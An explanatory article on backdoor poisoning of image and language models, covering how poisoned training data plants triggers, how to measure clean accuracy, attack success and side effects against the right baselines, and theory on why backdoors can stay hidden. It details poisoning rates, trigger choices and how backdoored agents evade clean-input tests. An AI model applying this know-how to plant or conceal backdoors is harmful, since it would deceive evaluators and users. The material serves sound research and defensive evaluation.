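# Side effects of backdoor poisoning on clean accuracy and unrelated tasks

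## What is a backdoored model compared with, and on what?

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a visual pattern. The attacker wants the model to behave normally on all other inputs. Researchers first described backdoors in 2017 and 2018, in image models that misread any picture with a small patch or watermark. They have since planted backdoors in models that classify text, transcribe speech and run commands on a computer.

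*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives the example of a backdoored sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews positive or negative. The trigger is the meaningless string "tq". The classifier labels reviews correctly unless they contain "tq", in which case it answers "negative" however positive the review is.

Training a backdoor into a model can make it worse at ordinary work when the trigger is absent, or make the trigger interfere with tasks the attacker didn't target. Testers detect these side effects by comparing the backdoored model with another model, and the result depends a good deal on which model they compare it with and which tasks they run.

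### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means putting altered examples into the training data so that the model learns the behaviour the attacker wants. For the review classifier, an altered example could be a positive review that contains the trigger and is labelled "negative". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, is usually small. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019), an early study of text backdoors, altered between 50 and 500 reviews, for poisoning rates of 0.5% to 5%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned at most 0.1% of a training text of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

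A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Poison can enter at either stage (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*), and the person who fine-tunes the model need not be the attacker. In the scenario studied in *The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an attacker publishes a backdoored pretrained model. A user downloads it, adds a small output layer and trains only that layer for their own task. The backdoored model can therefore be used for a task the attacker didn't plan for.

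In-context learning needs no further training. The user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, say "Terrible acting" with the label "negative" and "A great film" with the label "positive", then adds an unlabelled review, and the model continues the pattern. Given sentence pairs in German and English instead, the same model translates. An attacker who targets only one of these uses has to leave the rest intact, so *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes performance on other tasks a formal criterion for a successful backdoor. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, so a fair comparison gives both models the same prompts. Kandpal and colleagues also tested with prompt formats and label words that they had kept out of the poisoned training data.

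### The four test conditions

The target task is the one on which the attacker wants the trigger to work. Any other task used to test the model is an auxiliary task. A tester can run each task with or without the trigger, which gives four conditions. This table uses invented numbers for one language model with a backdoor aimed at film reviews. The auxiliary task is translation from German to English.

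| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Target task (film reviews) | Clean accuracy: 910 of 1,000 reviews labelled correctly, or 91% | Attack success rate: 490 of 500 positive reviews labelled "negative", or 98% |
| Auxiliary task (translation) | Auxiliary performance: BLEU score of 24.0 | Spread: BLEU score of 18.0, a fall of 6.0 |

Three of the measures have simple formulas:

Clean accuracy = correct answers on target-task inputs without the trigger ÷ all target-task inputs without the trigger

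Attack success rate = triggered target-task inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants ÷ all triggered target-task inputs

Auxiliary performance = average of S(model's output, correct answer) over auxiliary-task inputs without the trigger

S is any score that suits the task. In classification, it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average is the accuracy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the first two formulas in nearly this form. Kandpal and colleagues set a requirement for each of the three quantities. The attack success rate should be close to 1, and clean accuracy and auxiliary performance should not fall below the original model's.

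*BITE* (2022), a paper on text backdoors, calculates the attack success rate only over test items whose true label differs from the attacker's label. Including the other items would count correct answers as successful attacks. Suppose the attacker's label is "negative" and a tester adds the trigger to 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. A harmless classifier that ignores the trigger and is right on 93% of each group answers "negative" 465 times correctly and 35 times by mistake. Its attack success rate would be 50% over all 1,000 reviews but 7% over the 500 positive ones. Zhang and colleagues add the trigger to every test item and divide by the total. Their rates are so close to 100% that the choice hardly matters, but a middling rate calculated this way would be hard to interpret.

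Papers also define success differently. Hu and colleagues backdoored models that issue computer commands. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once, so their headline rate of 92.7% is not comparable with a rate from single attempts.

Spread is the effect of the trigger on an auxiliary task, and it has no standard formula. A tester can express it as a drop in score, as in the table, or as a change in the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They call spread a "backdoor complication" when it occurs in a model fine-tuned for an unrelated task.

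### What a BLEU score measures

BLEU scores a machine translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. *TensorBLEU* (2025) summarises the calculation, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, typically for n from 1 to 4, and wₙ is the weight of each length. To keep repetition from inflating the score, each sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Against the reference "the dog sleeps in the garden", the output "the the the the" gets credit for two of its four words. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

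BLEU scores from different papers may not be comparable. Researchers split text into words in different ways, which changed the scores so much that Post released a standard implementation, SacreBLEU, in 2018. It is safer to compare scores within one study, where the same software scores both models. But even then, BLEU and similar surface measures correlate poorly with human judgments, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) note in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and their translation competition lets human evaluation override its automatic rankings. A backdoored model may lose BLEU points because it mistranslates, because it picks different but acceptable words, or because it prints "negative" where a translation should be, and telling these apart requires reading the outputs.

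### Four baselines

A clean accuracy of 91% can be judged only against a baseline. Testers can choose from four: the model before tampering, a model trained identically on clean data, the backdoored model without the trigger, and a clean model given the trigger word. Extending the invented example to two more models shows how much the choice matters.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Triggered positive reviews labelled "negative" | BLEU, trigger absent | BLEU, trigger present |
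|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before tampering | 80% | 20% | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| Trained identically on clean data | 93% | 8% | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Backdoored | 91% | 98% | 24.0 | 18.0 |

The backdoored model's clean accuracy on film reviews is 11 points higher than the original model's, and its translation score is 3.0 BLEU points lower. These differences combine the effects of fine-tuning and poisoning. The attacker fine-tuned the model on film reviews, most of them correctly labelled, and that training alone raised accuracy on reviews and lowered translation quality. Comparing the backdoored model with one given identical training on clean data isolates the effect of poisoning. The backdoored model scores 2 points lower on accuracy and half a BLEU point lower on translation than that model, and these losses can be attributed to poisoning.

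The original model is still the right baseline for some purposes. A company deciding whether to replace it with a tampered copy would want to know the total change, whatever the cause. But the total change can be a misleading measure of what poisoning does. Kandpal and colleagues backdoored GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open language model, on a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, and its clean accuracy rose from 18% to 71%. They attribute such gains to the clean examples they mixed into the fine-tuning data. A clean-trained control would have shown how much the poison reduced the gain, if at all.

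Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one trained the same way is expensive because it requires training a second model. Hu and colleagues did this from scratch at three model sizes. On one test of command-writing, their largest poisoned models got the first token of the command right in 67.2% of cases, against 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. This gap may well be chance, so it should not be read as a benefit of poisoning. They trained each poisoned configuration three times from different random starting points but the unpoisoned model only once, so there is no way to know how much clean models differ among themselves.

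Comparing the backdoored model's outputs with and without the trigger needs no second model. The parameters stay the same, so any change in output must come from the change in input. In the invented example, adding the trigger lowers the score by 6.0 BLEU points. This comparison cannot separate the backdoor's effect from that of a stray word in the sentence, which could worsen any model's translation.

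A clean model given the same trigger word supplies the missing piece. In the table, the model trained on clean data drops from 24.5 to 23.0 when the word appears, so 1.5 points of the fall are the word's own doing:

Spread due to the backdoor = (24.0 − 18.0) − (24.5 − 23.0) = 4.5 BLEU points

The correction can make a large difference. Kandpal and colleagues also gave the trigger to their original models, which produced the attacker's label in 31% to 40% of cases in three of twelve combinations of model and task. For the smallest GPT-Neo model on news topics, the attack success rate was 34% before backdooring and 62% after, so backdooring added 28 percentage points, less than half of the 62%.

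The correction probably matters more when the trigger has a meaning. One of Zhang and colleagues' triggers is the word "Trump", which replaces the first word of a text. A news classifier with no backdoor might reasonably assign some articles to a different topic because of that name, and losing the original first word might also affect its predictions.

Where the attacker's behaviour is very unusual, a clean model is unlikely to produce it by accident. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned models to download and run a script from the attacker's address. Their clean models never did so on any prompt, with or without the trigger. The poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of the test prompts, some of which differed only in having a neutral identifier in place of the trigger. The trigger word itself, the surrounding text and chance can therefore explain almost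 none of the behaviour. Sentiment classifiers, by contrast, all answer "negative" often in normal use.

### Why small side effects pass for stealthiness

Stealthiness is how hard it is to notice, from a model's behaviour or its training data, that it is backdoored. Someone who downloads a model will normally check it with standard tests, which do not contain the trigger. If the scores match those of a clean model, they have no obvious reason to look further. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capability test on clean inputs shows no sign of their backdoor. *BITE* uses clean accuracy to measure stealthiness at the level of the model, separate from how suspicious the poisoned examples look to a reader. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) studies speech models and counts an attack as stealthier when the poisoned model's errors on clean recordings, in transcribing speech and guessing a speaker's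 age, stay closer to the baseline.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) argue that full stealthiness cannot be observed, because no finite set of checks covers every way of looking for a backdoor. Researchers can measure only particular traces. The team looked for traces of ten attacks on image classifiers in the triggered images, the model's internal representations and its parameters. Attacks that left little trace in one of these places often left a lot in another.

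Clean accuracy can also look good because the attack failed. In one configuration with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the classifier reached 88.1% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with 87.7% for the benign model, but the attack success rate was only about 0.6%. Clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence of stealthiness unless the attack success rate is also high.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can do far more tasks than anyone tests. A tester who ran only trigger-free film reviews on the invented model would see a deficit of two points, might well attribute it to chance, and would miss the lost BLEU points. A later translation test might disprove the claim that "the backdoor is stealthy", but no translation result could disprove the narrower claim that "clean accuracy on film reviews was within two points of a model trained identically on clean data".

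## Does poisoning lower accuracy on ordinary inputs of the target task?

Researchers have mostly measured accuracy changes of about a percentage point or less in either direction. Some have found larger changes, and some of the tests were too small to rule out a larger loss.

### Early results on images

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first backdoor papers, compared a clean network for reading handwritten digits with 90 backdoored ones. Each backdoored network learned to misread one digit as another whenever one corner of the image contained a bright pixel, and the 90 networks covered every combination of true digit and false answer. The clean network classified 99.5% of ordinary images correctly. The backdoored networks' accuracy on ordinary images ranged from 0.17 percentage points lower to 0.05 points higher.

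The next experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The backdoor made a detector classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. This table gives percentage accuracy on signs without stickers for the clean detector and three backdoored ones, each triggered by a different sticker.

| Type of sign | Clean | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
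| Speed limit | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

Gu and colleagues describe the averages as comparable, and two of the three are within a point of the clean detector's. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class that the poisoned stop signs were labeled as, fell much more, by 3.6 to 12.0 points. In another attack, which made the detector assign triggered signs to a random wrong class, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 86.4%.

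The clean digit network was also an imperfect control. For some digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change training settings, such as the step size, to make training on the poisoned data converge. A small difference in error could therefore come from these changes as well as the poison.

### The same pipeline with and without poison

Hu and colleagues made a much tighter comparison. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open family of language models. The poisoning rate in the main experiments was 0.1%. Each model then went through three more stages of training on clean data:

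- supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers
- preference training on pairs of better and worse responses
- reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check

The resulting agent turns plain English requests into computer commands. For each model size, the team also ran the same pipeline once with no poison in the pretraining text.

They measured capability after every stage. A model fresh from pretraining cannot yet follow requests, so at that point they used five general multiple-choice benchmarks, which are auxiliary tasks. After the later stages they used 300 trigger-free requests, each with a reference command, which test the target task directly. These are the scores for the largest models:

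| Stage | Test | Poisoned | Unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | Average of five benchmarks | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | First token of the command correct | 67.2% | 64.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | Whole command correct | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The gap on whole commands is about one command in 300. At the two smaller sizes, the poisoned models' benchmark average after pretraining was also within one point of the unpoisoned model's. Hu and colleagues plot the scores after supervised fine-tuning and preference training but don't list them, and report that the poisoned models match the unpoisoned one at every stage. WinoGrande, one of the five benchmarks, adds little to this evidence because models of this size score close to chance on it even without poison, so poisoning could hardly lower their scores.

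Without the trigger, the attacker's command appeared in 0.0% of responses to the 300 requests, for every model size and after each of the three later stages. Right after pretraining, three configurations produced it in at most 0.02% of samples, or one or two samples out of thousands.

The rare exceptions after the later stages, up to 0.06% of samples (roughly 19 in 32,000), came from a separate set of 1,000 computer tasks written to measure the attack but given here without the trigger. With 32 attempts per task, the poisoned models produced the command at least once on up to 1.0% of the tasks. The largest models reached 10.5% on the same tasks with the trigger present. The unpoisoned models never produced the command, so poisoning did change behaviour on ordinary inputs, though very rarely.

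### Clean-input checks with very little poison

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

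This backdoor makes a model write gibberish after the trigger. To check that the model otherwise wrote normally, the team had each model continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. Without the trigger, the continuations remained coherent. This check compares each model only with itself, so it would miss a decline in quality that affected both sets of continuations.

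For a second backdoor, they continued training Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, so that the trigger made it switch from English to German. Here they use "clean accuracy" for the share of trigger-free outputs that do not switch language. This is narrower than the usual measure, since a text can be in English and still be poor. In an experiment with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, clean accuracy did not change, but the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text soon removed most of these mistaken switches. A standard test set would not have revealed them, because it contains neither the trigger nor anything like it.

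Souly and colleagues then tested one backdoored Pythia model and the original on eight standard benchmarks. The backdoored model had 142,000 steps of normal training, 5 poisoned steps and 995 more clean steps, which matches the length of the original's training. Its scores differed from the original's by between −1.0 and +0.6 points, with an average of −0.04. The largest loss was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where accuracy fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. But the original's published score on that test is 21.5%, so repeating the evaluation changed the score by more than the poisoning did. The 995 clean steps also weakened the backdoor, and they may have repaired some damage that a test immediately after poisoning would have found.

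Their last check shows how misleading the wrong baseline can be. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They compared it with the original model and with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison. The comparison used 100 questions from each of four tests, including ARC (school science), PIQA (practical knowledge of the physical world) and XSTest (harmless questions that sound harmful).

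| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 7 to 30 points below the original model, but the model fine-tuned without poison scored even lower, so a comparison with only the original would wrongly blame poisoning for the loss. Part of the loss arose because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models often failed to answer with a letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its ability because its training data was more varied. If so, the model fine-tuned without poison is also an imperfect comparison, and the poisoned model's lead of 11 to 25 points over it should not count as a benefit of poisoning.

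Of the four tests, XSTest is the closest to the target task, deciding whether to refuse. Fine-tuning without poison raised the rate of needless refusals by 23 percentage points, and the poisoned model's rate was another 10 points higher. XSTest has so few questions that this 10-point gap could easily be chance.

### Poisoning rate and labels

On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that poisoning a larger share of the training images raised the error rate on clean images and made the attack more reliable. The attack worked with as few as 10% of the images poisoned, which is still a hundred times the main rate in the study by Hu and colleagues.

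At lower poisoning rates, the effect on ordinary inputs is harder to detect. Souly and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1% to 5% for their language-switching backdoor, and the models they checked stayed in English when the trigger was absent. When Hu and colleagues cut the rate for their largest model to 0.01% and then to 0.0005%, the attacker's command never appeared on the trigger-free tasks. However, the attack also almost stopped working, with success in 32 attempts falling from 20.0% to 0.8% and 1.4%, respectively. These were single training runs, so the slight rise at the lowest rate is probably noise.

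The effect of a given poisoning rate also depends on how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label, for instance by marking a negative review "positive". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive and keeps their labels. No example is mislabeled, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with "positive".

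Clean-label attacks need more poison than dirty-label attacks. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an open model with 80 million parameters, to judge the sentiment of reviews. They had to alter 4% to 5% of the positive reviews for a clean-label attack to work reasonably well, while a dirty-label attack reached 100% success with 20 altered reviews (0.2%).

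They also compared clean-label models with one fine-tuned the same way without poison. They poisoned 5% of the positive reviews in SST2, a set of short film reviews. This was 181 of the 6,920 training reviews, or 2.6%. The columns on the right show clean accuracy for four trigger positions in the poisoned reviews.

| Test set | No poison | End | Start | Random position | After tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
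| SST2 (short film reviews) | 90.66% | 90.61% | 90.72% | 90.45% | 90.72% |
| IMDb (full-length film reviews) | 89.16% | 86.65% | 86.20% | 88.60% | 89.43% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 93.15% | 92.72% | 92.79% | 93.54% | 93.06% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 93.08% | 93.33% | 93.40% | 93.73% | 93.31% |

Raghuram and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. That is right for SST2, where no difference exceeds about a fifth of a point, but hard to accept for IMDb, where accuracy fell by 3.0 points, or about 740 of 25,000 reviews, with the trigger at the start. The two trigger positions with the largest losses on IMDb also have the highest attack success rates on SST2. A tester who used only reviews like those in the training set would have missed the loss on IMDb. So would a tester who compared the poisoned models with FLAN-T5 before any fine-tuning, which scored only 75.86%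 on IMDb, almost 11 points below the model with the trigger at the end.

It is unclear whether clean-label or dirty-label poisoning lowers accuracy more. A fair test would compare attacks with equal success rates, since an equal poisoning rate would give the dirty-label attack a much stronger backdoor. Lyu ran both types at several poisoning rates and found little difference in clean accuracy between versions of each attack with and without an extra training objective. This comparison does not show how much either attack lowers accuracy relative to a clean model.

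### Is a difference of 0.67 points real?

Zhang and colleagues backdoored four language models by poisoning 1% of the IMDb training reviews and changing those reviews' labels. The table shows their results with "Trump" as the trigger and either "positive" or "negative" as the attacker's label.

| Model | Clean model | Backdoored, "positive" | Backdoored, "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.71% | 92.04% | 91.57% |
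| BART | 94.51% | 94.33% | 94.44% |
| GPT-2 | 94.26% | 94.37% | 94.41% |
| T5 | 94.04% | 94.37% | 94.29% |

Four of the eight backdoored models score lower than their clean counterparts, and four score higher. BERT with the label "positive", for example, scores 0.67 points lower. If the team used all 25,000 reviews in the standard IMDb test set, the backdoored model classified about 168 fewer correctly.

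Another 25,000 reviews of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, each measured on n reviews, it is:

Standard error of the difference = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

= √[(0.9271 × 0.0729 + 0.9204 × 0.0796) ÷ 25,000]

= 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points

The observed difference is 2.8 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 1.14 points, so the choice of test reviews is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The other BERT model lost 1.14 points, or 4.7 standard errors. The remaining six differences in the table are smaller than two standard errors.

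This formula treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of reviews. In fact both models judged the same ones, and they probably got many of the same difficult reviews wrong. A paired test, such as McNemar's, makes use of this by counting only the reviews on which exactly one model is right:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is the number of reviews that only the clean model gets right, c is the number that only the backdoored model gets right, and z is the difference in accuracy, measured in standard errors. The two accuracies fix b − c at about 168 but do not determine b + c, so a tester needs each model's answer to each review to calculate z. If the models made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 3,500 reviews and z would be 2.8, as before. If they disagreed on only 1,000, with b = 584 and c = 416, z would be 5.3.

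Pairing matters most for smaller losses. A gap of 0.3 points, or 75 reviews, is only 1.3 standard errors by the unpaired formula, so a tester would probably dismiss it. If the two models disagree on 1,000 reviews, the same gap is 2.4 standard errors by the paired test.

Small test sets leave much more room for error. Hu and colleagues tested their largest unpoisoned model on 300 requests and it scored 64.6%, a score that alone has a standard error of 2.8 points. Their test could easily miss a real loss of two or three points in command-writing.

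Even a convincing paired result would show only that these two trained models differ, not that poisoning caused the difference. Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same clean data, with the examples in a different random order, also produces models with different accuracies. Both BERT comparisons use the same clean model, so if that model were unusually accurate by chance, both backdoored models would look worse than they should. Switching the attacker's label from "positive" to "negative" changed BERT's clean accuracy by another 0.47 points, which could be due to the label or to random variation between training runs.

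Separating these explanations takes several training runs per condition. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With k clean and k poisoned runs, the standard error of the difference in average accuracy is 0.4 × √(2 ÷ k). With one run of each, this is 0.57 points, so a gap of 0.67 points could easily be due to chance. With five of each, it is 0.25 points, and the same gap would be fairly strong evidence that poisoning lowers accuracy.

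The extra runs have to include clean models. Hu and colleagues' pretraining average for their largest model size is based on 12 poisoned models, covering two triggers, two types of poison and three random starts, but only one clean model. If the 12 are treated as repeats of a single condition, the standard error of the difference between poisoned and clean models is 1.04 times the standard deviation between runs. Adding more poisoned models could not bring that ratio below 1, but adding one clean model would cut it to 0.76. This would take a lot of compute, as pretraining a single model of this size took 4.5 days on 16 high-end processors.

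## Why can a model learn a backdoor and keep its clean accuracy?

A model can learn a backdoor and keep its clean accuracy when the trigger moves inputs into a region where ordinary inputs never fall. Training can then change the model's answers in that region without changing them anywhere else. This can happen even in a linear classifier with two features.

### A classifier with two features

The classifier receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

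Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model outputs "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. Suppose x₁ measures how favourable a film review's wording is, from −5 to 5, and x₂ is 0 for every ordinary review. The trigger sets x₂ to 1. This table compares the weights (1, 0), which ignore x₂, with the weights (1, −10).

| Review | x₁, x₂ | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −10) |
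|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 4, 0 | 4 (positive) | 4 (positive) |
| Unfavourable | −3, 0 | −3 (negative) | −3 (negative) |
| Favourable, with trigger | 4, 1 | 4 (positive) | −6 (negative) |
| Unfavourable, with trigger | −3, 1 | −3 (negative) | −13 (negative) |

On ordinary reviews the second term is zero, so the two classifiers score each review identically and have the same clean accuracy. When the trigger is present, the second classifier subtracts 10 from a number that is at most 5, so it always outputs "negative". The two classifiers therefore label every favourable review that contains the trigger differently.

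Ordinary training can find such weights. Changing w₂ has no effect on the score of a clean review, so training on clean reviews does not move w₂. Only the poisoned reviews, which are favourable but carry the trigger and the label "negative", affect it. With w₁ at 1, any w₂ below −5 makes the model label all the poisoned reviews "negative", and adding more clean reviews would not undo this.

Suppose someone uses the same weights to classify product reviews, in which x₂ varies between −0.5 and 0.5 but sentiment still depends only on x₁. A review with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 2 with the weights (1, 0) but −2 with the weights (1, −10). If the two features vary evenly and independently over their ranges, the backdoored classifier gets 25% of product reviews wrong and the other gets none wrong. x₂ never reaches 1, so the trigger never appears in these reviews.

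A classifier trained only on clean film reviews could fail in the same way. Training on those reviews leaves w₂ at its initial value, unless the training method also penalises large weights, which shrinks w₂ towards zero. Here too, a tester would need a control model trained on clean data to attribute errors on product reviews to the poison.

### Memorization capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) introduces a general measure of this idea called memorization capacity. It counts how many sets of irrelevant inputs a model can label arbitrarily while doing its ordinary task perfectly.

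The definition starts from a distribution D of ordinary inputs, a true rule h* that labels every input correctly, and a class H of classifiers from which training can choose. For a linear model, H contains every possible choice of weights. The memorization capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, that meet a demanding condition. However one assigns a label bᵢ to each set Xᵢ, H must contain a classifier h such that:

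- h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ
- h(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from D

In the two-feature example, the triggered reviews form one such set. The weights (1, −10) label them all "negative" and the weights (1, 10) label them all "positive", while both match the true rule on every ordinary review. The memorization capacity is therefore at least 1.

Manoj and Blum prove that this quantity decides whether an attack is possible. They count only sets that the attacker can reach, by applying an allowed trigger to all the inputs of the class under attack. If the capacity for such sets is at least 1, a successful backdoor attack exists. If it is 0, no attack can meet their definition of success. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

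- There are two classes, and each makes up at least 2% of ordinary inputs.
- H contains the true rule, so a perfect classifier is available.
- The trigger does not change the true label of an ordinary input.
- The learner picks a classifier with the lowest possible error on the training set.

How many poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on how complex H is and how reliable the attack should be, but not on the amount of clean data. This fits what Souly and colleagues found, that a near-constant number of documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes, although language models fall well outside the theorem's assumptions. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

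Linear models can easily have high capacity. If the inputs have d features but ordinary data lie in a subspace of s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. For example, with 1,000 features and data in 100 dimensions, the capacity is at least 900. If d is large enough compared with s, and the true rule separates the classes by a sufficient margin, even a random direction works as a trigger. The attacker then doesn't need to know what the ordinary data look like.

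The two-feature classifier has zero capacity if both features vary, ordinary inputs fill a disc around the origin, and triggered inputs must also stay inside the disc. The classifier divides the disc with a straight line through its centre. Any weights that divide the disc differently tilt this line and mislabel a wedge of ordinary inputs, so the classifier can't learn anything extra without making such errors.

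Full coverage does not always protect a model, because capacity can also come from the model's flexibility. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label switches twice along that line, and the model allows up to ten switches. The model can use two of its eight spare switches to isolate a single point and give it any label, so its capacity is at least 4. A single point has zero probability, so mislabeling it does not change clean accuracy.

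Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if some classifier in H fits all the clean and all the poisoned training examples. Their zero-capacity theorem therefore rules out only backdoors that cause no loss of clean accuracy, and an attacker might still partly succeed with some loss. The assumption about the learner also matters. In one linear setting, with a trigger no longer than the margin between the classes, they show that a learner required to keep that margin cannot fit a heavily poisoned training set perfectly, which would be a warning that something is wrong with the data.

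### A bound on lost accuracy

Real models make mistakes even without poison, and a short calculation limits how much of their error can fall on clean inputs. Let r be the poisoning rate, and count a triggered example as an error when the model does not give the attacker's label. On new examples with the same mixture of clean and poisoned data as the training set:

Total error = (1 − r) × clean error + r × triggered error

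The triggered error cannot be negative, so:

Clean error ≤ total error ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.01 and a total error of 5%, the clean error ranges from 4.04% if the attack never works to 5.05% (0.05 ÷ 0.99) if it always works.

The same reasoning gives almost no information about whether the attack worked. The error on triggered inputs is at most total error ÷ r, which is 500% in this example and therefore no limit. At a low poisoning rate, a model with a low total error must do well on clean inputs, but it may or may not have learned the backdoor.

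The calculation takes the low total error for granted, and a model too simple to learn both tasks might not achieve it. Even then, the damage has a limit if training finds the classifier with the lowest total error in its class. That classifier cannot have a higher total error than the best clean classifier would have on the same mixture. At worst, the clean classifier gets every triggered example wrong by the attacker's standard, which adds r to its total. It follows that:

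Clean error ≤ best possible clean error + r ÷ (1 − r)

Poisoning can then add at most 0.1 percentage points to the clean error at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 1.01 points at 1%, and 11.1 points at 10%. This largely explains why measured losses at low poisoning rates are so small. The largest loss that Zhang and colleagues found at 1%, 1.14 points for BERT, exceeds the limit by less than the standard error. Losses could also exceed the limit because real training uses limited data and does not always find the best classifier.

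### How far the trigger lies from ordinary inputs

Memorization capacity distinguishes directions in which ordinary data never vary from those in which they do. Most real data vary at least a little in every direction, so the backdoor's effect depends on how much they vary in the trigger's direction and how far the trigger moves an input. Wang, Kundu and colleagues derived bounds that account for both with a finite training set in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023).

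In their model, each training example has probability r of being poisoned. The attacker adds a fixed vector, the trigger, to a poisoned input and gives it the target label. Risk is the average gap between the probability that the model predicts and the correct probability, under a chosen loss function. Their upper bound on the poisoned model's clean risk has this form:

Clean risk ≤ mixture risk ÷ (1 − r) + K × [overlap ÷ (1 − r)]^α

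The mixture risk is the model's risk on data with the same share of poison as the training set, and K and α depend on the loss function. The overlap is the probability that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues use the class with the larger probability. They assume that ordinary inputs become rarer with distance from the class average, and that the trigger is at least four times as long as the gap between the class averages along the trigger's direction.

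The first term is the same as in the simple bound. The second appears because ordinary and triggered inputs can overlap, and where they do, the best prediction for the mixture is a compromise that is wrong for both.

Suppose each class follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction. A trigger of length 4 gives an overlap of 32%, since a quarter of its length is one standard deviation. The overlap drops to 4.6% at length 8 and 0.3% at length 12. Choosing a direction with half the standard deviation has the same effect as doubling the trigger's length.

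The bound on the risk for triggered inputs has the same form, with r in place of 1 − r. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean bound multiplies the mixture risk by 1.01 and the triggered bound by 100. Wang and colleagues conclude that a high poisoning rate damages performance on clean data and a low one makes the attack unreliable. They also prove lower bounds, which imply that some damage is unavoidable in large samples if the trigger moves inputs close to where ordinary inputs are common.

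For normally distributed data, the best direction for the attacker is the one in which the data vary least. The trigger's length must also grow roughly with √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples, so going from a thousand examples to a million raises the required length by only about 40%. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, as with x₂ in the two-feature example, a trigger of any length works in that direction.

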